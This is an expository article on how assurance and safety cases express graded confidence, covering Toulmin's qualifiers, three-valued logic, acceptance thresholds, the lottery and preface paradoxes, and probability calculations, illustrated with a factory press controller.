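# Graded qualifiers in assurance arguments: how claims are marked possible, likely or near-certain

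## Assurance arguments and what a qualifier says about a claim

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has some critical property. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Companies in many industries write assurance cases, and regulators use them to decide whether a system may go into service. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), the manifesto for a stricter way of writing such cases, dates the demand for an explicit argument in addition to test reports to the 1970s. In the 1990s engineers began to organise the argument as a tree of claims that rests on evidence, and developed two diagram notations for it, Goal Structuring Notation and Claims-Arguments-Evidence.

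Engineering evidence seldom settles a claim completely. Testers run a finite number of tests, analysts work from models, and the people who list hazards may miss one. Writers of assurance cases therefore use qualifiers, which are words such as "possible" and "likely" or numbers such as "95%", to show how strongly they assert a claim. But "likely" can describe at least four different things, and a calculation that mixes them up produces a number with no clear meaning.

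### A small assurance case

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) discusses a four-claim case taken from earlier work by Zhao and colleagues. The top claim, the conclusion of the whole case, is "System S is safe". Its premises are two subclaims, each about one hazard. A sideclaim concerns the list of hazards. If S were the controller of a factory press, for example, the case might run as follows.

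- Top claim: the press controller is safe.
- Subclaim A: the controller never starts a stroke while the guard is open. Evidence: 5,000 trials with the guard open, none of which produced a stroke.
- Subclaim B: the controller always stops the stroke when the operator releases the button. Evidence: an automated analysis of the stopping code, which found no faults.
- Sideclaim: these two hazards are the only ones, singly or in combination. Evidence: the record of a hazard analysis by a competent team with an accepted method.

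The trials show only that 5,000 attempts produced no stroke. The useful claim is "never starts a stroke", and an engineer needs some theory of testing to infer it from that result.

The sideclaim does a different job from the subclaims. It justifies the step from the subclaims to the parent claim above them. If there were a third hazard, say a stroke after a power cut, both subclaims could be true and the press still dangerous. Once the sideclaim is in place the step is deductive, which means that the parent claim cannot be false if everything below it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, write such a step as

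(sideclaim ∧ subclaim A ∧ subclaim B) ⊃ top claim,

where ∧ stands for "and" and ⊃ for "implies". Logically, then, the sideclaim is one more premise. The reason to keep it apart is practical: the conditions on a step are often where most of the remaining doubt lies.

In an inductive step, the premises only suggest the parent claim. Bloomfield and Rushby discourage such steps because each contains an unstated doubt, and they would rather the writer find and state the missing premise. An argument is sound when its steps are valid and its assessors accept its premises as true. Soundness is yes-or-no, which leaves no obvious room for "likely". The premises still allow degrees of certainty, because "accept as true" here means that the assessors find a premise reasonable or plausible, which is less than certain.

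### Toulmin's qualifier and the dispute over "probably"

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) point out in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* that the layout of assurance cases has its roots in philosophy. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued against formal logic as a model for everyday reasoning and replaced premise and conclusion with a longer list of parts, each of which answers a question that a challenger might ask.

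Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, explains the parts of an argument with Toulmin's own example. Someone claims that Harry is a British subject. When a challenger asks what the claim is based on, she gives her data, which is that Harry was born in Bermuda. When the challenger asks how this supports the claim, she gives a warrant, a general rule that licenses the step: a man born in Bermuda is generally a British subject. The rule fails if neither of Harry's parents was British or if he has changed his nationality, and Toulmin called such exceptions rebuttals. If the challenger doubts the rule itself, the speaker can cite the British Nationality Acts as its backing.

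The qualifier in this example is "generally". It applies first to the warrant, and the speaker normally carries it over to the claim, so that Harry is *presumably* a British subject. On this view, a qualifier on a conclusion reflects how reliable the supporting rule is.

Most of Toulmin's parts have a counterpart in the press example. Evidence and subclaims serve as data. Rebuttals correspond to defeaters, the stated reasons why a claim, a piece of evidence or a step might be wrong. The sideclaim states the conditions under which the warrant applies. The qualifier has no fixed counterpart, and the strict method of Assurance 2.0 largely removes the need for one inside a step. Hitchcock insists that a warrant is a rule of inference, not a premise, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby turn the conditions on the rule into a premise that assessors can investigate. A doubt that Toulmin's speaker would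 express by "presumably" thus becomes a doubt about whether the list of hazards is complete, which is more useful because an engineer can do something about an incomplete list.

Toulmin held, contrary to what most engineers would assume, that a speaker who says "It will probably rain this evening" makes a statement only about rain, not about a probability. *Toulmin's modal qualifiers* (Botting, 2018) explains that "probably" makes the speaker's commitment to rain tentative or reserved, much as it hedges the promise in "I will probably come to the party". Toulmin's evidence was that someone who thinks the forecast wrong replies "It will not rain", whether or not the speaker said "probably". He accepted that a speaker needs suitable grounds, such as past frequencies, to use the word properly, but denied that those grounds are part of its meaning.

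The main objection comes from the philosopher John Searle, who called this kind of reasoning a speech act fallacy because it mistakes what people do with a word for its meaning. If "probably" meant only that the speaker was making a guarded assertion, a past-tense sentence containing it should imply that someone made a guarded assertion in the past. But an engineer who writes that a valve was probably going to fail last winter does not report that anybody said so then. Conditionals raise a similar problem. Someone who says "If the valve will probably fail within a year, replace it" has not asserted, even guardedly, that the valve will fail.

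Botting concludes that Toulmin correctly described one use of "probably" but mistook it for the word's meaning. Botting suggests, without defending the view at length, that the word always refers to a probability, understood as a relation between the claim and all the evidence. His objection seems to succeed against Toulmin's theory of meaning, but it leaves intact Toulmin's observation about use, which matters more for assurance cases. Botting notes that people guard their assertions even when their premises logically suffice, if a mistake would have serious consequences. An engineer's "probably safe" may therefore reflect how serious a mistake would be as well as how likely it is. If a reader uses a verbal probability scale to convert "probably" into a percentage, that percentage may represent something the engineer was not estimating.

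### Four things that "likely" can describe

An engineer who writes "The press is unlikely to start with its guard open" about the factory press could mean any of the following.

| What "unlikely" describes | The sentence spelled out | What would lead the engineer to revise it |
|---|---|---|
| The content of the claim | With its guard open, the press starts on fewer than one attempt in 10,000. | A higher rate of failures in service |
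| The assessor's confidence in the claim | I am 95% sure that the press never starts with its guard open. | Any news that bears on whether the claim is true |
| The strength of the step | The trials suggest, without guaranteeing, that the press never starts with its guard open. | A proof that the trials covered every relevant condition |
| The quality of the knowledge | I judge a start improbable, but I have seen only a summary of the trials. | Better data or models, even if the estimate stays the same |

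The content of a claim and confidence in the claim are easy to confuse, because the same number can be used for both. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that 99.9% confidence in the absence of critical faults differs from a reliability better than 99.9%. Suppose that a system fails, independently and at random, on one demand in 1,000, so that its reliability is 99.9% per demand. Its chance of completing 5,000 demands without a failure is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or about 0.7%. Suppose instead that an assessor is 99.9% confident that a system has no critical faults. A system without such faults never suffers a critical failure, so the assessor should put the chance of 5,000 demands without a critical failure at 99.9% or more.

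The strength of a claim and the confidence in it can also move in opposite directions. Several safety standards grade systems by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (low) to 4 (high). Bloomfield and Rushby suggest in the 2020 manifesto that an assessor who is 90% confident that a system meets SIL 3 might, with some further modelling, become 99% confident that it is better than SIL 2. The second claim is weaker, but a reader who sees only the percentages could think it is the more favourable finding about the system.

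Confidence in a claim can also differ from the strength of the step that leads to it. In the press example, the step to the top claim is deductive and could not be stronger, but if the assessor seriously doubts the list of hazards, the argument gives her little confidence that the press is safe. Conversely, an assessor may be very confident of a claim after seeing evidence that contributed almost nothing, because she was already very confident of it.

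That leaves the quality of the knowledge, which risk analysts call strength of knowledge. Two assessors may both be 95% sure that the press never starts with its guard open, one after a month with the trial records and the other after a glance at the summary. A reader can't tell from the figure how either assessor arrived at it. Hafver and colleagues raise this as a general difficulty for quantitative methods, because an analyst who puts such numbers into a model gets out a number that doesn't reflect the quality of the knowledge. They cite four conditions that the risk analyst Terje Aven and others set for strong knowledge, all of which must hold: the assumptions are very reasonable, the experts broadly agree, there are enough reliable data, and the analysts understand the phenomena well and have models that predict well. When the knowledge behind a claim is not strong, Hafver and colleagues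 treat the claim as undecided, a third value beside true and false.

A percentage can in principle express the content of a claim, an assessor's confidence, or the strength of a step in the argument, if the writer says which. Strength of knowledge is harder to fit on the same scale because it concerns how much trust the percentage itself deserves, so someone has to record it separately.

### Probability inside the argument and outside it

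In their 2025 report, Bloomfield and Rushby order the claims in an assurance case by how much they involve probability. Unconditional claims, such as "the implementation is correct" with respect to its specification, involve it least. Next are qualitative claims about chance, such as the claim that the new system will be no less reliable than the old one, followed by quantitative claims of the form "reliability is better than x". Claims explicitly about confidence, such as "95% confidence that reliability is better than x", involve it most. A single assurance case may contain all four kinds.

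Where a claim mentions reliability or confidence, the argument has to contain reasoning about probability to support it. Bloomfield and Rushby call this internal probabilistic assessment. Some nuclear protection systems work this way. The top claim states a probability of failure on demand, the evidence consists of random tests that imitate real use, and a statistical theory connects the two. For instance, a system that fails on one demand in 1,000 has a chance of just under 5% of passing 2,995 independent random tests in a row. An engineer who has seen that many tests without a failure may claim, in the statistician's sense of the phrase, 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. (The statistician's 95% is a property of the test procedure. To turn it into a degree of belief, the engineer also needs an opinion about the failure rate from before the tests.)

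In external probabilistic assessment, a claim such as "The press controller is safe" stays unconditional, and an assessor estimates from outside the argument the probability that it is true. The assessor does the same for the evidence and every claim in between, usually working up from the bottom of the tree. In Assurance 2.0, this assessment may begin only after the argument has passed the test of soundness.

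An external assessment can accompany any claim, whether or not the claim mentions probability. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is redundant for claims that already state a confidence. That seems right only if the stated confidence covers every source of doubt. In the example of the 2,995 tests, the 95% covers only chance in the selection of tests. The test oracle, which decides whether each test has passed, might be faulty, or the testers might have run the wrong version of the software. In the 2020 manifesto, a separate branch of the argument addresses these doubts. If a case has no such branch, someone outside the argument still needs to assess how far to believe the 95%.

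### Subjective probability, ignorance and dependence

In external assessment, confidence is a subjective probability, a person's judgement of how likely a claim is to be true, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain). Doubt is one minus confidence, so confidence of 0.95 leaves doubt of 0.05. Assessors can draw on measured frequencies, but their judgement is not itself a measurement, and two competent assessors can disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer assessors to reach their figures by consensus and rational methods.

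A subjective probability may reflect randomness in the world (aleatory uncertainty) or ignorance about the world (epistemic uncertainty). Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a coin. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, the number of heads is uncertain because tosses vary. If a stranger supplies the coin, it is also uncertain whether the coin is fair. Suppose the stranger's coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. The probability of heads on the first toss is 0.5, as it is for a fair coin. But a single toss removes all the uncertainty about the stranger's coin, while the next toss of a fair coin remains unpredictable no matter how many times it has been tossed. In the factory press, a relay that sticks at random is like the fair coin. A programming fault is more like the stranger's coin because it is either in the code or not, and "a 5% chance of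 a fault" describes what the assessor knows.

The stranger's coin also shows why assessors cannot simply multiply probabilities together. The conditional probability P(B | A), read "the probability of B given A", is the probability that B is true on the supposition that A is. The probability that both are true is always

P(A ∧ B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

Two claims are independent when the truth of one does not change the probability of the other. P(B | A) then equals P(B), and the probability that both claims are true is the product of their separate probabilities. Tosses of a fair coin are independent, so the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With the stranger's coin, heads on the first toss guarantees heads on the second, so the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, even though the probability of heads on each toss alone is still 0.5.

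As with the stranger's coin, one hidden fact often bears on several claims about an engineered system. In a software example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a designer may need to show that programs on a shared computer cannot take each other's processor time and cannot write into each other's memory. These claims are logically separate, but the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces both, so a fault in it could defeat both.

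Suppose an assessor has confidence of 0.95 in each of two claims. If the claims were independent, her confidence that both claims are true would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Suppose instead she thinks that if the first claim is true, the kernel is probably good, so the second claim has a probability of 0.99. Her confidence that both are true is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. But to keep her overall confidence in the second claim at 0.95, she must give it a probability of only 0.19 if the first is false.

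## True, false or undecided: three-valued logic and acceptance thresholds

Few assessors could defend a figure such as 0.19 for the probability of one claim if another is false. An assessor who distrusts such figures can instead sort the claims of an assurance case into true, false and undecided. A claim is undecided when the evidence doesn't settle it. The assessor then needs rules for working out the value of a compound claim from the values of its parts. The usual rules are the strong Kleene tables, which the American logician Stephen Kleene devised.

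### Kleene's tables

| A | B | not A | A and B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | True | True |
| True | Undecided | False | Undecided | True |
| True | False | False | False | True |
| Undecided | True | Undecided | Undecided | True |
| Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Undecided | False | Undecided | False | Undecided |
| False | True | True | False | True |
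| False | Undecided | True | False | Undecided |
| False | False | True | False | False |

An undecided claim may yet turn out true or false. A compound claim with an undecided part therefore gets a definite value only if the other part is enough to fix it. "A and B" is false if A is false, whatever the value of B, and "A or B" is true if A is true. When the values are ranked from false through undecided to true, "and" takes the lower of the two values and "or" takes the higher.

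In the case for the factory press, suppose the assessors accept that the controller never starts a stroke with the guard open, but nobody has finished analysing the stopping code. The two subclaims taken together are undecided. If a trial then produced a stroke with the guard open, they would together be false, whatever the analysis found.

### Why undecided is not a probability of one half

Undecided stands between true and false, but it is not equivalent to a probability of about 50%. If a claim A is undecided, the tables make "not A" undecided, and "A or not A" undecided too. Yet the probability of "A or not A" is exactly 1, because one of the two must hold. Similarly, "A and not A" comes out undecided, although its probability is 0. This happens because the tables use only the values of the two parts and ignore that one part is the negation of the other.

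Suppose the press runs either version 1 or version 2 of its software, and the records do not show which. Analysts have found that both versions stop the stroke correctly. An engineer might write the argument as "it runs version 1, and version 1 stops the stroke, or it does not run version 1, and version 2 stops the stroke". Each half contains an undecided part, so the whole is undecided, even though the press stops correctly whichever version it runs. The engineer can avoid this by stating "the press runs one of these two versions" as a single claim. The purchase records may well establish that claim, and the conclusion then follows without anyone knowing which version is installed.

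Probabilities also combine differently from Kleene's three values. In Kleene's logic, if A and B are both undecided, "A and B" is undecided. If A and B each have a probability of 50%, the probability that both are true can be anything from 0 to 50%. The stranger's coin, which has either two heads or two tails, gives both extremes. Two heads in a row have a probability of 50%, but heads followed by tails is impossible, although each of those results has a probability of 50% on its own. Logicians call "and" truth-functional in Kleene's logic because the values of the parts fix the value of the whole. It is not truth-functional for probabilities, so no table can give the probability of "A and B" from the probabilities of A and B alone.

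A probability of one half may reflect excellent knowledge, as it does for a fair coin. Although the claim that the next toss will be heads is undecided, it is true that the coin lands heads about half the time. When chance matters, an engineer can use only the values true and false by writing the probability into the claim, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend.

### True only on strong knowledge

Hafver and colleagues, most of whom work for the assurance company DNV, reserve true and false for claims that rest on strong knowledge. Their assessor begins with the claims at the bottom of the tree and judges each by Aven's conditions for strong knowledge, which they adapted to fit single claims. All four of the adapted conditions must hold:

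- **Direction.** The evidence points consistently one way and is plentiful and representative enough for a reliable conclusion. Somebody has actively looked for counter-evidence.
- **Interpretation.** The reading of the evidence is neither controversial nor ambiguous, and somebody has looked for biases and tacit assumptions that could change it.
- **Source.** The assessors trust the source, and it has no conflict of interest. Failing that, a trusted party without such a conflict has verified the evidence.
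- **Method.** The people who gathered the evidence applied a recognised method correctly. If the method is new, qualified and independent experts have found it appropriate.

A claim that fails these conditions may still enter the argument as an assumption if someone can control whether it holds. The operator must have a reliable way to enforce it, or to notice when it stops being true and respond. If the operator cannot control it, it must be reasonable to demand that someone else do so. A claim that passes neither test is undecided, although the writer can try to break it into claims that are easier to settle.

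Evidence varies in quantity and sources vary in trustworthiness, so an assessor must decide how much of each is enough to meet the conditions before applying the logic.

She uses Kleene's tables for "and", "or" and "not" to move up the tree, plus a special rule for the sideclaim. If the sideclaim is true, the parent claim takes the value of the subclaims below it. If the sideclaim is false or undecided, the parent is undecided, whatever the subclaims are. In the press example, a gap in the list of hazards does not show that the press is dangerous, because the controller may handle the missing hazard. Joining the sideclaim to the subclaims with "and" would give "false" here, which is a stronger conclusion than the gap justifies.

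Hafver and colleagues try their method on a machine-learning tool that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the tool detects cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. The direct evidence concerns a narrower subclaim, that the tool's hit rate on test images matches that of experts who look at the same images. Hafver and colleagues judge the knowledge behind this subclaim strong because the results were clear and statistically valid and they trusted the people and methods involved.

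Inferring the top claim from the hit rate requires the sideclaim that experts' performance on images is representative of their performance in a physical inspection. Three other statements are relevant to this sideclaim.

- The test images resemble the images that inspectors collect in the field. Hafver and colleagues suppose for the sake of the example that strong knowledge supports this.
- The collected images cover at least the areas that a physical inspection would have covered. They treat this as an assumption, since the operator can control and check it.
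- Experts might generally find more cracks in person than in images. This is a defeater, and the evidence settles it neither way.

The defeater is undecided, so the sideclaim is too. By the special rule, the top claim is then also undecided, even though the subclaim about the hit rate is true. To settle the defeater, someone has to compare what experts find on a real structure with what they find in photographs of it. More tests on the same images would not help.

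The example shows how the rules work, but it can't show whether different assessors would reach the same values. Hafver and colleagues say they have not yet tested the method on real cases.

They also give a probabilistic version of their sideclaim rule. If A stands for the subclaims taken together, B for the sideclaim and C for the parent claim, then

P(C) = P(A) × P(B) + 0.5 × (1 − P(B)).

If the sideclaim B is true, C is as probable as the subclaims A. If B is false, C has a probability of 0.5, which here represents complete ignorance. With P(A) = 0.95 and P(B) = 0.9, the probability of C is 0.855 + 0.05 = 0.905. Swapping the two values gives 0.855 + 0.025 = 0.88. The same amount of doubt lowers the probability of C less when it is about the sideclaim than when it is about the subclaims, because C still has a probability of 0.5 if the sideclaim is false. The formula assumes that A and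 B are independent.

Hafver and colleagues say that such a formula could help an analyst find which doubts influence the conclusion most, but they warn against it because probabilities may suggest more precision than the knowledge can support. For example, 0.05 of the 0.905 in the worked figure comes from the case where the assessor has no idea whether C is true. The formula can also give a more favourable result when knowledge gets worse. If P(A) is only 0.2, a fall in P(B) from 0.9 to 0.5 raises P(C) from 0.23 to 0.35. P(C) has moved towards 0.5 because the assessor knows less, but a manager who saw only the two results would think that the system had become safer.

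### True, false and unsupported in Assurance 2.0

In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) use the values true, false and unsupported to track which parts of a case are under challenge. Suppose a reviewer of the press case objects that all 5,000 trials took place in a warm workshop. Until someone investigates this objection, or defeater, the claim it challenges is unsupported. If investigators refute the objection, the claim returns to the value it would have had without the challenge. If they confirm it, the claim remains unsupported rather than becoming false, because trials in the cold might have gone just as well. The exception is an exact defeater, which states the negation of the claim it challenges, so the claim is false if the defeater is true.

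An unexamined objection thus has the same effect on the claim as a confirmed one, even though the first calls for investigation and the second for repairs to the argument or perhaps the system. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore tell users to look at the defeater's value as well as the claim's.

In Assurance 2.0, a false subclaim or sideclaim makes the parent claim unsupported rather than false. A reasoning step has the form "if the premises are true, the parent is true", so nothing follows about the parent when a premise is false. Concluding that the parent is false would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. For example, a step might be "if the automated analysis reports no faults, the stopping code is correct". If the analysis does report a fault, the code may still be correct, since the report may be a false alarm.

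The following table compares the value of the parent claim under three rules.

| Subclaims together | Sideclaim | Plain "and" | Hafver and colleagues | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | True | True |
| False | True | False | False | Unsupported |
| True | False | False | Undecided | Unsupported |
| True | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Unsupported |
| False | Undecided | False | Undecided | Unsupported |

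The two methods disagree only when the sideclaim is true and the subclaims are false. Which is right depends on what the sideclaim establishes. If the press does start with its guard open, it is dangerous, and an assessor who called the top claim unsupported would understate what she knew. Hafver and colleagues' rule gives the better answer in that example because the subclaim is necessary for safety. When a subclaim is sufficient but not necessary, as with the report of no faults, the rule turns a false alarm into a finding that the code is faulty. The rule is safe only where the sideclaim establishes that the parent is true if and only if the subclaims are. Neither value permits approval, so the difference has little effect on whether to approve a system, but it affects whether engineers re-examine the argument or the machine.

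Some software for checking assurance cases also distinguishes false claims from claims that nobody has established. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) translate an Assurance 2.0 case into logical rules, which a program uses to search for a proof of the top claim. The program has two kinds of negation. Classical negation requires a proof that the claim is false, whereas default negation requires only that the program fail to prove it true. In their introductory example, a father has to decide whether a student called Tim is a safe driver for his son. The case doesn't cover the condition of Tim's car, so the father has good reason to hesitate even though nobody has shown that the car is unsafe. Murugesan and colleagues use default negation to explain why the program cannot prove a claim, which directs the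 writer to what is missing.

### Gaps, slight doubts and ignorance

Three-valued logic prevents an average from hiding an unexamined subclaim. In a case with ten necessary subclaims, an assessor might be 99% confident of nine while nobody has examined the tenth. If she scored the tenth at 50% and took the mean, she would report 94%, which would suggest a small shortfall spread evenly over the case. Under Kleene's tables the conjunction is undecided, and tracing that value down the tree leads to the unexamined subclaim.

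Assurance 2.0 treats unresolved defeaters very strictly. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to the most capable AI models, states that a single unresolved defeater leaves every claim above it unsupported, including the top claim, and makes any probability that assessors had attached to those claims meaningless.

Three-valued logic can give very different states of knowledge the same label. For example, a manufacturer's own staff may have recorded thousands of successful trials of one press controller, with the only weakness being that no independent party has verified the records. Another controller may never have been tried at all. In both cases, the claim that the controller never starts a stroke with its guard open fails the conditions of Hafver and colleagues, so it is undecided. The labels don't help a factory owner decide which controller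 to try out under supervision. A reader also can't tell from the top claim's value whether one subclaim is undecided or thirty are.

Hafver and colleagues consider whether all undecided claims are equally important. They answer that nobody should accept an argument that still contains an undecided claim, so the presence of one is reason enough to refine the argument. That rule is good while a system is being designed, but less helpful when someone reports a new weakness in a system already in service, because engineers cannot investigate everything at once. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends that developers address the most significant defeaters first, which requires judging some doubts to be more serious than others.

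Assurance 2.0 also uses degrees when dealing with doubts that never go away, which assessors may accept as residual if the risk is small enough. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system built to tolerate two faults. A third fault remains possible, so assessors estimate its likelihood and effects before deciding whether to accept the case. A three-valued assessment can therefore reach "true" partly because assessors have judged a probability to be negligible. Belief functions, which divide one unit of belief among a claim, its negation and "don't know", are another way to distinguish slight doubt from total ignorance.

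### Accepting evidence above a threshold

In *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby (2015) proposes keeping ordinary two-valued logic and confining all doubt to the evidence. He divides an argument into evidential steps, which lead from observations such as test results to a claim, and reasoning steps, which lead from claims to further claims. If a step uses both evidence and a subclaim, the writer can separate them by inserting an extra claim above the evidence.

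For an evidential step, assessors weigh the evidence, either by calculating probabilities or by informal judgement. If the weight crosses a threshold, they accept the claim and treat it as a true premise in the reasoning steps, which must all be deductive. In the press case, the assessors would decide whether 5,000 trials are enough to accept that the controller never starts a stroke with its guard open. If they accepted this claim, they would ignore any remaining doubt about it in the reasoning above it. An argument is sound in Rushby's sense if all its reasoning steps are valid and all its evidential steps cross their thresholds.

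Rushby gives two reasons for excluding steps in which the premises merely suggest the conclusion. First, assurance cases are too large for anyone to grasp whole. An assessor can check a deductive step by itself, but has to look beyond a step with a gap, because the step is acceptable only if the gap is insignificant or something elsewhere in the case fills it. Second, nobody can estimate the size of the gap. A writer who knew anything about the missing premise would be irresponsible not to state it, and one who knows nothing about it has no basis for an estimate.

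The argument about size seems too strong. An engineer may not know which hazard her list omits but still know from past projects how often similar lists were incomplete. Rushby could reply that she should then state "the list is complete" as a premise and use that record as evidence for it. This is a good reply, but the threshold for the new premise must then account for the kind of doubt he wanted to keep out of the reasoning.

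Thresholds also explain how less dangerous systems can have cheaper assurance cases. DO-178C, the guidelines for software in civil aircraft, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic (Level A), 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. If the argument behind Level A is sound, it is not obvious how an argument with fewer objectives could also be sound. Rushby rejects dropping a subclaim, because a deductive step is no longer valid without one of its premises. He allows engineers to keep the subclaim and accept it on weaker evidence, or to restructure the argument. The Level D argument, for example, omits the detailed low-level requirements and goes in a single step from the high-level requirements to the source code.

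On this view, the thresholds indicate how strong a sound argument is. Rushby concedes that they are an incomplete measure, because a Level C case could use the same thresholds as a Level D case for the evidence they share and still be stronger.

### The lottery and the preface

A rule that accepts whatever is probable enough can lead to contradictions. The philosopher Henry Kyburg published the best-known example, the lottery paradox, in 1961. Suppose the threshold for acceptance is 95% and a fair lottery has 20 tickets, exactly one of which will win. The probability that ticket 1 will lose is 19/20, or 95%, so the claim that it will lose is accepted. The same holds for each of the other tickets. But if the rule also allows deduction from accepted claims, it follows that all 20 tickets will lose, which contradicts the fact that one will win.

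Kyburg (2013) explains in *Probabilistic Acceptance* that raising the threshold does not remove the problem, because a larger lottery restores it. At a threshold of 99%, 100 tickets are enough. *Lottery paradox, DNA evidence and other stories* (2021) shows how the probability that every ticket considered loses falls as more tickets are included: it is 99/100 for one ticket, 98/100 for two, and zero for all 100.

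An engineer could face the same problem with a batch of 20 guard sensors, exactly one of which is defective. Each sensor has a 95% chance of being good. If she accepts each as good and combines the claims, she concludes that none is defective, although she knows that one is.

Some philosophers have tried to save the acceptance rule by requiring that accepted claims be consistent. In a simple version, one accepts probable claims one at a time and stops before they contradict what one already accepts. The engineer who works through the sensors in order would then accept 1 to 19 as good and conclude that number 20 is defective, although the chance of that is only 5%. Starting from the other end, she would have blamed number 1. Keith Lehrer proposed instead to accept a claim only if it is more probable than every claim that conflicts with it. Kyburg objects that this fails in a lottery where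 the tickets have slightly different chances. One accepts that the least likely ticket will lose, then that the next will, and so on, until one accepts that the likeliest ticket will win, even if its chance of winning is tiny.

Assurance cases are usually closer to the preface paradox, which David Makinson described in 1965. An author has checked and believes every statement in her book, but writes in the preface that it no doubt contains some mistakes, as long books do. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet her statements and her preface cannot all be true. A safety engineer is in the same position if she is willing to sign each of 300 claims but expects a case of that length to contain at least one error.

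Kyburg finds the same situation in scientific measurement. If errors follow a normal distribution, 99.7% of readings lie within three standard deviations of the true value, so a careful scientist can be confident that any one reading does. Among 1,000 independent readings, however, the chance that at least one lies outside that range is about 93%. Often the scientist has no reason to reject any particular reading, so she cannot remove the inconsistency by identifying which readings lie outside the range.

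### Twenty premises at 95%

Consistency rules do not help with the doubts that accumulate in an ordinary assurance case. Suppose a case rests on 20 independent premises, and assessors accept each at 95%. The premises are consistent, but the probability that all of them are true is 0.95 to the power 20, or about 36%. Even with 14 premises, it would be below one half. If Rushby's threshold were 95%, the 20-premise argument would be sound, even though its assessors would think it more likely than not that at least one premise was false.

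The figure of 36% is the probability that every premise is true, but a system can be safe even if a premise in its assurance case is false. Since the steps are deductive, confidence in the top claim should be at least 36% and may be much higher. In the press case it would not be much higher, because each subclaim rules out a hazard and a single uncontrolled hazard makes the press dangerous. The premises of a real case are seldom independent, which can raise or lower their joint probability.

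Kyburg avoids the contradiction by accepting the individual claims but not their conjunction. In the lottery example in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013), one can simply say that a given ticket will not win, but when asked whether two given tickets will both lose, one may have to say that one does not know and give the probability. Accepting the claims individually is not enough for an assurance case, because its top claim depends on all the premises at once.

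Kyburg therefore adds a bound on the loss. If each of k premises has a doubt of at most ε, then any conclusion that follows from them together has a probability of at least 1 − kε, whether or not the premises are independent. For the 20 premises at 95%, this guarantees nothing, since 1 − 20 × 0.05 is zero. But an assessor who wants to guarantee a probability of at least 95% for the top claim can work backwards and allow each premise a doubt of at most 0.05/20, or 0.0025, which is a threshold of 99.75%.

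The guarantee should be higher when more is at stake. For Kyburg, to accept a claim is to act as if it were true within some range of decisions. If the ratio of possible loss to possible gain always lies between 1:3 and 3:1, a probability of 0.75 leads to the same choices as certainty, so one may as well accept the claim. But suppose the loss from using an unsafe press would be 99 times the gain from using a safe one. Using the press is then worthwhile on average only if it is at least 99% likely to be safe. To guarantee 99% with 20 premises, Kyburg's formula requires a probability of 99.95% for each.

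This reply supports Rushby's view that thresholds should vary with risk, but it also shows that they must depend on the size of the argument. A threshold that is adequate for five premises may be far too low for 200. Assessors also face a practical limit, because few people can tell whether their confidence in a claim is 99.95% or 99.5%, and for 20 premises that is the difference between a guarantee of 99% and one of 90%.

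Bloomfield and Rushby answer instead that soundness was never meant to measure confidence. In the 2024 paper, they call soundness the most important assessment but acknowledge that it "lacks graduation". If engineers test a program less thoroughly and lower the threshold to match, the argument remains sound, but its conclusion deserves less confidence. In their 2025 report, they say that logic and probability have different purposes, so a verdict of soundness doesn't establish how likely the conclusion is to be true.

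Bloomfield and Rushby also ask for more than a percentage before anyone accepts a premise. Assessors must have considered and countered objections so thoroughly that they are confident no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. This standard, which they call indefeasibility, should raise confidence in each premise well above 95%. It deals less well with the preface paradox's worry that a long case contains some mistake, because that worry does not identify a claim that anyone could investigate. An assessor who has answered every specific objection may still reasonably expect a mistake somewhere. To judge how serious this worry is, she needs to know how much doubt remains in each premise, which a verdict of "accepted" does not show.

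## From a piece of evidence to a probability for a claim

The doubt that remains in a premise depends first on the evidence for it. In Assurance 2.0, engineers bring evidence into the argument in two steps. They use the evidence to support a claim about what was measured, then use that claim to support another about what the measurement shows.

### Measured claims and useful claims

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from software testing. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them and record how much of the code they exercise. The records support a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, in this case that the tests achieved the specified coverage. In aviation the specified coverage may be modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. From the measured claim the engineers infer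 a useful claim, which states what the evidence means for the system, in this case that the software contains no unreachable code. Unreachable code, such as a debugging routine that programmers disabled but left in the program, is hazardous because a fault could make it reachable, with unpredictable results.

A theory of testing justifies the inference. Roughly, if tests written from the requirements exercise all the code, none of it is out of reach in normal operation. The inference may also need a sideclaim, for example that the engineers measured coverage on the object code that the machine executes and not on the source code. Bloomfield and Rushby then calculate

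confidence in useful claim = P(useful claim | measured claim) × confidence in sideclaim.

If the two factors are 0.97 and 0.98, multiplying them gives a confidence of about 0.95 in the useful claim. This figure is conservative because it leaves out the chance that the useful claim is true even though the sideclaim is false.

The formula treats the measured claim as certain because it only describes the evidence. In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby use a sideclaim about the provenance of the evidence to cover doubts about the test oracle or the version tested, and an assessor can add her confidence in the sideclaim as a further factor. The conditions that Hafver and colleagues set for strong knowledge divide similarly into those about what the evidence shows (direction and interpretation) and those about whether to trust it (source and method).

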